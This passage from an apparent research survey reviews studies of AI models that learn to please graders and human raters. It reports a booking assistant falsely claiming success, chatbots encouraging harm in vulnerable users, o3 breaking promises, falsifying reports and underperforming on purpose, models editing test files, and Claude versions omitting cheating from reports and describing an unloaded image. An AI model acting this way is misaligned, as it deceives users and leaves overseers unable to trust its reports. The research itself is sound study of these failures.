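The booking assistant's behaviour is the closest to giving a convincing wrong answer. Its booking tool returned an error that users could not see, and users gave the assistant bad ratings when it mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. The software agent that hides its error messages, in the invented example, has the same incentive.

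Williams and colleagues then used another language model to remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully from the training data. The booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it began to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by questioning a trip to New York because of the weather. This deception was subtler and still earned good ratings. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data.

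In a further experiment, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot received a short description of each user that suggested whether they were easily persuaded. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to those users and gave the others appropriate advice. A test that averages over all users could easily miss the harmful replies.

The chatbot adapted to the person it was talking to, but it could have done so without any belief about ratings, because training could have linked certain descriptions to certain replies. Paid annotators are harder to target this way. The model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general.

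Language models, rather than real people, wrote the users' messages and ratings, and Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting was unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users may give such feedback, and that this is enough to produce the behaviour. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) later adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful or one-sided replies. The researchers mainly measured how much more harmfully a model treated these users than the others.

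Larger models did better in the therapy setting and worse in the other two. The rank correlation between a model's size and its harmful behaviour was −0.84 for therapy, 0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics. (A value of 1 would mean that harm always increased with size, and −1 that it always decreased.)

To find the reason, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to resemble the therapy one. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between model size and harm. The correlation came close to that in the therapy setting only when they also stated explicitly which users were vulnerable and removed differences in how users wrote. Larger models seem better both at following explicit cues to be cautious and at detecting and exploiting a user's wish for approval.

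Safety training also seemed to matter, as two 7-billion-parameter models without it behaved about as badly in the therapy setting as the smallest chatbots, while their safety-trained versions showed little or no harmful behaviour. The training method used by Eshuijs and colleagues may have helped preserve this protection. They compared five replies to the same prompt, so a model that almost never wrote a harmful reply had little chance to learn from one. Williams and colleagues had picked the 10 best and 10 worst conversations out of 160, so a rare harmful reply could have a large influence.

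In the therapy and advice settings, safe replies that asked the user a question also earned higher ratings, so a model could please users without encouraging harm. A language model gave all of this feedback, and a second language model often disagreed with its ratings. It is also unknown whether the pattern continues in models much larger than 14 billion parameters.

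## What happens when models are trained to persuade or to be checked

Wen and colleagues studied unintended sophistry, in which nobody sets out to train a persuasive model. Other researchers have deliberately rewarded or selected answers for being right, being easy to check or changing someone's mind. Their experiments show the effects of each kind of pressure, but not how strong that pressure is in ordinary training.

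### Right answers that people struggled to check

Training that rewards only correctness can also make mistakes harder to catch. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

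OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a test in which 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. Half of the solutions were. The contractors became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, especially on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve. They made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

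This reward didn't depend on a reader, so it can't have favoured convincing mistakes. People can therefore get worse at judging a model's answers even when training doesn't reward the model for looking right. This effect may explain part of Wen and colleagues' result on programs, but probably not all of it, because their false positive rate rose much less when they trained models on correctness.

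### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. Each round had three steps:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
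3. They added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and started again from the original models. The next verifier could then learn to reject the tricks that had fooled the last one.

Each prover's reward depended on v, the amount by which a solution's score exceeded the average for that problem. If v was positive, the helpful prover earned v for a correct solution and −v for a wrong one, while the sneaky prover earned the reverse. Either prover got −1 for any solution that scored no better than average.

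This rule puts convincing the verifier ahead of being correct. When Kirchner and colleagues put correctness first, the two provers quickly developed different writing styles. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of finding its errors.

OpenAI uses a maths problem to show how the sneaky prover changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In an early solution, the prover calculated 5 times 9 as 36, which is easy to spot. In a later one, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's age, then correctly calculated 5 times 15 as 75. A reader has to go back to the question to find that mistake.

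Over successive rounds of training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more quickly and more accurately. By the end they did as well as they had with the original model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems. The prover was not trained on human judgements, so learning to write solutions that a small model could check also made them easier for people to check.

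People's accuracy on the sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but this result comes from a flawed pilot study. Its ten participants judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their accuracy.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover with the verifier's score alone, which is close to ordinary RLHF. The prover eventually learned to score highly with wrong answers, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on these failures generally delayed this. But people in the same flawed pilot became no better at judging the prover's solutions.

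### What it cost, and what followed

The prover-verifier game produced only about half the improvement that came from rewarding correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% with the correctness reward. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax and suspected that it was partly avoidable. Their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same piece of writing, and they suggested having another model write the explanation.

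Kim and Lee used small, older models. They first trained a solver for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a verifier could check, while keeping the same answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in roughly the original way.

This removed the tax, but the translator also repeats the solver's mistakes. About 43% of its tidy solutions end in a wrong answer. The method is useful only if readers can catch those errors, which Kim and Lee didn't test with people.

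The original experiment used one set of easy problems and needed a known answer to each. When answers are known, developers can already reward correctness directly. The method is needed more for tasks that are hard to check, where it depends on clear writing carrying over from problems with known answers to problems without them. Kirchner and colleagues hoped for this but did not test it.

### Debate between persuasive models

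In debate, which needs no known answers, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions from QuALITY, the collection that Wen and colleagues later used. The debaters could read the passage each question was about, which was hidden from the judges. For comparison, some judges instead heard from a single adviser, a model that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

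| Judge | Question only | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers made models more persuasive without retraining them. A model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and another model, which had not seen the passage, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive.

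The approval model, in which a judge accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, helps to explain the difference. If a single adviser is right half the time,

judge's accuracy = (1 + a − b) / 2

An accuracy of 54% means a − b is only 0.08, so a single adviser gained almost nothing by being right when the judge was an AI. With human judges, a − b was 0.56.

In a debate, only the difference between the two sides matters, as in Chatbot Arena's ranking. Khan and colleagues used the similar Elo system from chess. If arguing for the right answer is worth d rating points, then

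judge's accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A judge accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage, d, of about 200 points for the side arguing for the right answer. Polish that adds 100 points to both sides leaves d unchanged, so it doesn't make the judge less accurate. More persuasive models did better on both sides, but they improved more when arguing for the right answer, so d grew.

Models arguing for the right answer had more evidence to use because they could quote the passage. A tool compared each quotation with the text and marked exact matches as verified, and the judges were told to trust only those. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, AI judges became less accurate in both debate and single-adviser sessions, because a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. When they kept the quotations and removed the arguments, accuracy was higher than with both, so the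 models' own prose helped the wrong answer more than the right one.

Verified quotations alone were not enough, since the single advisers could also use them and their persuasiveness still lowered accuracy. A genuine quotation can mislead if the next sentence contradicts it, as some selective quotations did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. An opponent who has read the passage can quote that next sentence, and the judge can trust that the quotation is real.

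The study tested human judges only with highly persuasive models, so the evidence that accuracy rises with persuasiveness comes from AI judges. Khan and colleagues expect that debate will need verifiable evidence to be useful, since a debater could otherwise invent a whole alternative story.

### Later tests of debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate without a hidden passage. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The share of people who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, while with a single adviser it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, the changes were +6.9% with debate and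 −1.3% with a single adviser.

People did better with debate than with a single adviser in all three studies, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two options. It is also far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where judges could rely on verified quotations. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the quotations may account for only part of the gap.

AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation from experiments on code and logic problems. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. Where debate failed, judges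 checked far less once a critic had joined in, and treated its objections as evidence in themselves. A single independent critique produced most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

A critic can save a hurried judge time by pointing to the step that matters, but a judge who accepts the criticism without checking that step is still relying on a quick read.

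Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it and the first replies, and then an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe this work as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. They also cite an experiment in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

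### Political persuasion and accuracy

An ordinary chatbot answers without an opponent, so it is more like the single adviser. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, and measured how far opinions moved compared with a control group. They also used a language model with web search to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

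The table compares several ways of changing a model's persuasiveness. Both columns are in percentage points.

| Change to the model | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks the most persuasive of 12 or more replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 (all models) | −16 (GPT-4o of March 2025) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
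| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.7 | −2.5 |

The changes of +0.3 and −0.7 were not statistically significant. In the other three rows, persuasion rose and accuracy fell.

Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people. Telling models to fabricate made their claims less accurate but no more persuasive. Persuasion depended on the number of claims, rising about 0.3 points with each additional one. After accounting for that number, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccuracy made a difference. The inaccuracy probably arose because models pushed to supply more facts ran out of reliable ones.

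With the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, conversations contained an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one overall. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which would leave about 24 seconds for each of the 22 claims. That is too little time to check them all, so even a fairly long conversation can amount to a quick read.

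The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is the closest to ordinary training, because OpenAI made the changes rather than the researchers. The newer version was more persuasive and less accurate. It may have learned to produce convincing answers, but OpenAI's changes are not public, and a single pair of versions can't show what caused the difference.

### Reinforcement learning on belief change

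Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model selected among replies but did not change the model that wrote them. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the arguments. Small models with 4 and 8 billion parameters acted as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Each had a fixed list of evidence, faced no defence counsel, and was rewarded for increasing an AI juror's belief in the defendant's guilt.

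When a juror started with a 10% belief in guilt, the smaller model raised that belief by 49 points before training and by 86 points after 100 training steps. Fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six over the same steps. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

Honest methods could also earn reward. Logical arguments were associated with larger changes in belief, as were misrepresentation, fabrication and pressure on the juror. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, so training could reinforce whichever was easiest for the model.

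Wei and colleagues tested whether the models could recognise their own fabrications by asking them whether particular claims were true. Models from later in training accepted more of the same fabricated claims, and all the models did worse when the question came in the middle of the trial. Some fabrications were therefore probably mistakes that the model would have classed as true. But models trained to recognise fabrications almost perfectly still used about as many misleading or coercive tactics as before. The ability to recognise false claims was not enough to stop models from making them when only belief change earned reward.

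Penalising the tactics worked better, more than halving the number per trial, but the models became much less persuasive than those trained without a penalty. The same AI model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the tactics afterwards, so the trained models may partly have learned tactics that it fails to detect.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about people because its juror was an AI. Fabrication was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but when Hackenburg and colleagues instructed a model to fabricate, it did not become more persuasive to people. An AI grader may therefore reward invented evidence that would not make an argument more persuasive to a human reader.

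### Arguing for something false

True facts often support both sides of a political question, so a model can persuade people without misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested claims that were nearly all false. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. Unless marked otherwise in the table, its instructions allowed it to lie.

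| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

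When models were free to lie, arguing for the truth gave no consistent advantage on average, although very large changes of mind were more common when the chatbot argued against a theory. In the first study, people rated arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). Training on such ratings would favour the misleading chatbot.

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the effect of the false case by about two-thirds and left the true case almost as strong. In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it did not do so and often argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points in these conversations. In the rest, it argued for the theory but had only 64% of its usual effect. This is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that fabrication added nothing, because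 there are plenty of true facts on either side of a tax policy debate but far fewer in favour of a false conspiracy theory.

Even when GPT-4o kept mostly to accurate claims, it could still raise belief by selecting suggestive facts and omitting their context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. A reader who checked every sentence would find little wrong, so checking individual claims protects less against paltering than against the invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

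GPT-5.2, which is not in the table, behaved as if it already had the accuracy instruction. When told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. The other three recent models nearly always complied, so the difference comes from how developers train their models, not from greater ability in general.

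People were also more careful about what they would say in public. Participants in the last study wrote a social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory greatly reduced their willingness to share posts supporting it, while arguments for a theory had little effect on sharing, even though both had changed private beliefs by about the same amount. An annotator's click is more like a private belief than a public post, since nobody else sees it and a mistake has little consequence for the annotator.

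After each conversation in which the chatbot promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief in the theory by 19 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. The rebuttal served the same purpose as an opponent's reply in a debate, but it came after the conversation had ended. The warning itself probably accounts for some of the effect.

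## Whether models act on what they expect a grader to want

The training experiments don't show whether a model acts on what it believes about its grader, but the reasoning that some models write down seems to show that they do. In one test, a user asked an unfinished version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded even numbers. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model reasoned that it should output an even number and returned 4.

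A model's written reasoning doesn't always show when it is acting on what it expects a grader to want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests designed to bring out this behaviour. Two unfinished versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%, so in some transcripts the model apparently acted on the grader's preference without mentioning it.

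Prompts that reveal a grader can also make a model suspect a test, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. When GPT-5.5 saw that a grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, it treated the contrast as a test and submitted the users' style. It may have done so out of loyalty to users, or because it guessed that the test's real grader would reward that loyalty.

### Teaching a model opposite facts

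Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, avoid the prompt altogether. They put the belief into the model by further training:

1. They describe an imaginary world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. A language model turns each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
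3. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and count how often each one shows the behaviour.

In one of the documents, a script for an instructional video, programs that used list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) passed 96% of a grader's quality checks. The documents describe only what the authorities reward or prefer. If they had also described AI models following those preferences, the trained copy could have imitated those models.

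The result is the grader gap. If f is the behaviour, G the grader, D the other authority and R the rate at which a copy shows f, then

grader gap = R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − R(G wants the opposite, D wants f)

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both authorities, 100 percentage points for one that always follows the grader, and −100 for one that always follows the other authority.

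The second authority keeps a model from inferring one party's wishes from another's. In a preliminary experiment with only one authority, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and used list comprehensions.

### Keeping or breaking a promise

In one programming task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It can't complete the task without that tool, so it must either break the promise or admit failure. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another copy learned the reverse.

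Højmark and colleagues ran this on an early and a late version of o3, both saved during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Neither version had had any safety training. The experiment did not include the o3 that OpenAI released, so the 87% figure does not directly measure how often that model would break a promise.

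Højmark and colleagues use log-odds for most results because a gap in percentage points can understate a change when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the early version, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded completion (0.40/0.60 against 0.24/0.76). In the late version, they were about 68 times as high (0.87/0.13 against 0.09/0.91).

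The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. The other copy changed much more, keeping its promise 91% of the time even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. The documents made a usually dishonest model honest by changing its belief about the grader. A model could score as honest on a safety test for the same reason, and its honesty might not last once it believes that nobody is grading honesty.

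In the early version, both sets of documents cut promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so many documents about honesty makes a model more honest, regardless of who wants it to be. Comparing the two copies of the model removes most of this effect, because both sets discuss honesty.

The researchers hand-picked one transcript from the late version that shows the whole chain of reasoning. The model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission, worked out that the unit tests would fail, and decided to make the promise and break it. In a second test, the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports, and the gap was again small in the early version and large in the late one.

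### Coding style, where nothing is at stake

Honesty is complicated to test because a model has other reasons to be honest or dishonest. Højmark and colleagues therefore worked mostly on three choices of coding style that don't affect whether a program is correct, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. To cover all six pairs of authorities, with three styles and two directions for each pair, they had to train 36 copies of each version of o3. They tested four versions on 14 sets of coding tasks.

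The gap in the grader's favour grew from the early versions to the late ones, whichever authority the grader was paired with. The gap changed comparatively little for pairs without the grader, such as users against the leadership. The growth was clear on short Python problems and the promise-breaking task, but the evidence was mixed on two other main sets of tasks.

The flat results for the other pairs suggest that the model did not just become more obedient to authorities in general. They are weaker evidence against another explanation, that later versions absorb the documents better. Better absorption would make a slight preference for the grader show up more strongly, but it would leave the gap between users and EU law near zero if the model cared equally about both. The researchers examined this explanation separately, along with the possibility that later versions remember more of the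 documents because they reason for longer, and found that neither accounted for the results.

### Models with known dispositions

To check that their method didn't always point to the grader, Højmark and colleagues tested it on models trained to please a known authority. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points on list comprehensions.

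On the three other sets of tasks, the model that was supposed to please users was measured as slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new preference least well. Their explanation is plausible, and the method did detect a shift towards users. But the explanation also implies that a small gap in an unfamiliar model is hard to interpret.

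For a second check, the researchers used two models they had not trained. Redwood Research had rewarded these models for passing unit tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The table shows their average grader gaps on list comprehensions, in percentage points.

| Model | Before training that led to cheating | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

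The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so a model that had learned only to edit them would have had no reason to change its coding style. Training seems to have taught the models something more general about satisfying graders. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b started cheating more readily than Kimi K2.5, which matches the difference in the gaps.

The original gpt-oss-120b, a finished model that people use, showed a gap of 33 points, so sensitivity to graders is not confined to half-trained versions of o3. The sensitivity varies between models. The original Kimi K2.5 barely responded, although documents about OpenAI's graders and leadership may be less relevant to a Chinese model.

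The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, on mostly short and simple tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found no gap in a new model, it could be because the model doesn't seek reward or because training on the documents hadn't worked.

### Metagaming

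OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, examines o3's written reasoning over the same training run. A language model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it is given. In the test about falsifying reports, o3 wrote that "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability". In another, it wrote about whether hidden tests would detect how it had got round the task's requirements.

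Metagaming became more common during this stage of training in both alignment and ability tests. Open suspicion that a scenario was an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests and stayed at zero in the ability tests. Longer reasoning can't explain the trend, because metagaming also increased in a test where reasoning length hardly changed.

Models that reasoned more about graders did not always behave differently. In a survey designed to reveal whether a model seeks power, o3 reasoned about more kinds of oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned answers was about the same at the end as at the start.

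The later alignment training had very different effects from one test to the next:

- When o3 faced an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.
- In the test about falsifying reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%.
- In a test where a high score would stop the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions, here deliberate underperformance, from 1.7% to 10.8%.

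OpenAI could not yet tell whether the apparent success in the second result came from the model learning to be honest for its own sake, or from the model still thinking about graders but no longer writing this down.

Written metagaming was rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its programming agent, and in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures exclude any metagaming the models did not write down.

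### Unspoken awareness in Claude

While training Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic looked for thoughts about graders that the models did not write down. It published the results in June 2026 in the models' system card, the report on testing that accompanies a release. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activations into short English descriptions. For each training episode, they translated the activations at 50 random tokens in the model's output. Claude then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. Awareness counted as nominal if the model only registered that a grader existed, and as exploitative if it seemed to be considering how the grader would interpret its actions.

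The tool's output is sometimes made up, so Anthropic checked it against a second measure. The researchers recorded the activations for the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and for longer versions that mentioned grading, and used the difference to measure grader awareness. This measure tended to be higher where the first tool had detected awareness. A third technique detected nothing, which Anthropic attributes to shortcomings in the technique.

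Awareness was much more common in coding exercises where Anthropic thought there was a high risk that the model would exploit a language-model grader, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Anthropic charts the rates but doesn't give the figures in the text. The commercial site Digital Applied (2026) reads the chart as showing awareness in about 24% of episodes in the high-risk group, including exploitative awareness in 6%. Both nominal and exploitative awareness became more common during training, nominal awareness more so. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught far fewer cases.

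To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers weakened it by subtracting the corresponding direction from the model's activations. Three habits then became less frequent in what the model told users about its code:

- describing minor decisions as judgement calls;
- drawing attention to its own good conduct;
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions.

The model's reward for its behaviour also fell, so the habits had probably been increasing that reward. The content of the solutions and the approach to programming changed much less. Anthropic calls the effects mainly superficial and doubts whether the habits are desirable.

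A user who has no time to read the code may still accept a program because of a statement that it follows every instruction. If such statements accompany good and bad work alike, they make the work look better without indicating its quality. The experiment did not measure whether this was the case, or whether users caught more mistakes once the statements became rarer.

Grader awareness was much weaker when Anthropic's staff used the model for real work. The researchers also rewrote training prompts to look more like real requests, which reduced both the habits and the reward but reduced grader awareness only modestly. Something else in the training prompts must therefore also have encouraged the habits. Anthropic made all these measurements on a different version of the model from the one it released, and warns that the final model could give significantly different results.

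### What Claude leaves out of its reports

The same system card includes an experiment that varied how a reader might receive a disclosure. The models worked on problems whose answers were easy to find in leaked files. One prompt was neutral, a second described using leaked information as cheating, and a third asked the models to report any leak they saw. Anthropic counted only the episodes in which a model had seen leaked information.

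Calling the use of leaked information cheating made every Claude model less likely to mention it in its final explanation. When asked directly afterwards, the models admitted it in the vast majority of cases. Even when the prompt asked for a report, Mythos 5 failed to mention leaks in about a quarter of the episodes.

A model that adapts its report to the reaction it expects would behave this way, because it would expect a worse reaction to an admission once the prompt calls the act cheating. But people also tend to keep quiet about cheating, and a model could have picked up that pattern from their writing without predicting anyone's reaction. The prompt also gave the model information about the act itself, not only about how a reader might react.

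In one case, Mythos 5 found the finished solution to a programming task in the project's history and used it, which the task did not forbid. It left this out of its report to the user and presented the work as ordinary engineering. Its translated activations described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and "not just 'matching the grader'". In another case, a user asked about an image that had failed to load, and the model described the image in detail while its translated activations repeatedly mentioned fabrication.

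The second case resembles optimising for a quick read in the strongest sense, where a model gives a convincing answer even though it could tell that the answer is wrong. Anthropic cautions that the translations show which concepts a model associates with its situation, but can't by themselves establish that it is reasoning about those concepts or acting on them. The researchers found these cases by searching for worrying transcripts, so the cases don't show how often such things happen.

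Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) measures how often the model explicitly mentions a grader, excluding episodes in which the prompt mentions one. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model already did so in most long agentic programming episodes. The rate hardly rose after that, so the awareness must largely have come from earlier training. The rate was about 5% by the end in exercises meant to teach good behaviour, where awareness is more worrying because it could undermine the teaching.

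Anthropic doesn't think the model was gaming the grader in most of these episodes, and its figures on cheating partly fit that view. On a large set of programming exercises, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. But attempts to cheat were much more common. On exercises that several recent models shared, a classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end.

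### Habit or pursuit

Researchers disagree about how to interpret behaviour like this. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex is something a model does because doing it earned reward in similar situations during training, whereas flexible reward-pursuit involves working out what would earn reward in the current situation.

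The essay argues that the problems Greenblatt has catalogued in current models look like reflexes. The surface behaviour persists despite people's attempts to stop it, but the model doesn't adapt it to serve a longer-term aim as circumstances change. The essay makes the same point about Fable's peculiar writing style, which continues even when evidence in the conversation should remove any reason for it. If the model wrote that way to please, it should stop for a user who plainly dislikes it.

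This is good evidence that the model isn't trying to please its user. It is weaker evidence that the model isn't seeking a grader's approval, because users and graders can want different things. The late version of o3 broke its promise while recalling that OpenAI's leadership would disapprove. A model like that could keep a style that annoys its user if it still believed that graders liked it. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the model's beliefs about graders and find that its style stayed the same.

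Højmark and colleagues did change that belief, and a fixed reflex doesn't easily explain the result. Two copies of the same version of o3 moved towards different quotation marks, one single and one double, depending on which the grader was supposed to reward. Earlier training can't have instilled a reflex for each of two invented facts, but it could have instilled a more general habit of recalling what a grader rewards and acting on it. Such a habit differs little from pursuit, since it would also adapt to new graders.

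The experiment on Claude is easier to reconcile with reflexes, even though weakening the model's awareness of graders weakened its habits. A sign that an episode is graded might trigger the habits, much as the layout of a game level made the program that never learned to look for the coin run to the right. Anthropic changed how strongly the model represented a grader, but not what the grader rewarded. If the grader had preferred reports with no talk of good conduct, a model acting on reflex would have kept including it, while a model pursuing reward would have dropped it.

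Both accounts can also be true of one model. Højmark and colleagues hold that a model may seek reward on some kinds of task and not others. They suggest that it might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary conversation, but reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training. The reflex account would then better fit complaints about models in everyday use, because Anthropic found little awareness of graders there. Pursuit seems more likely in training and tests, where models have more reason to expect a grader.

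### Graders and hurried readers

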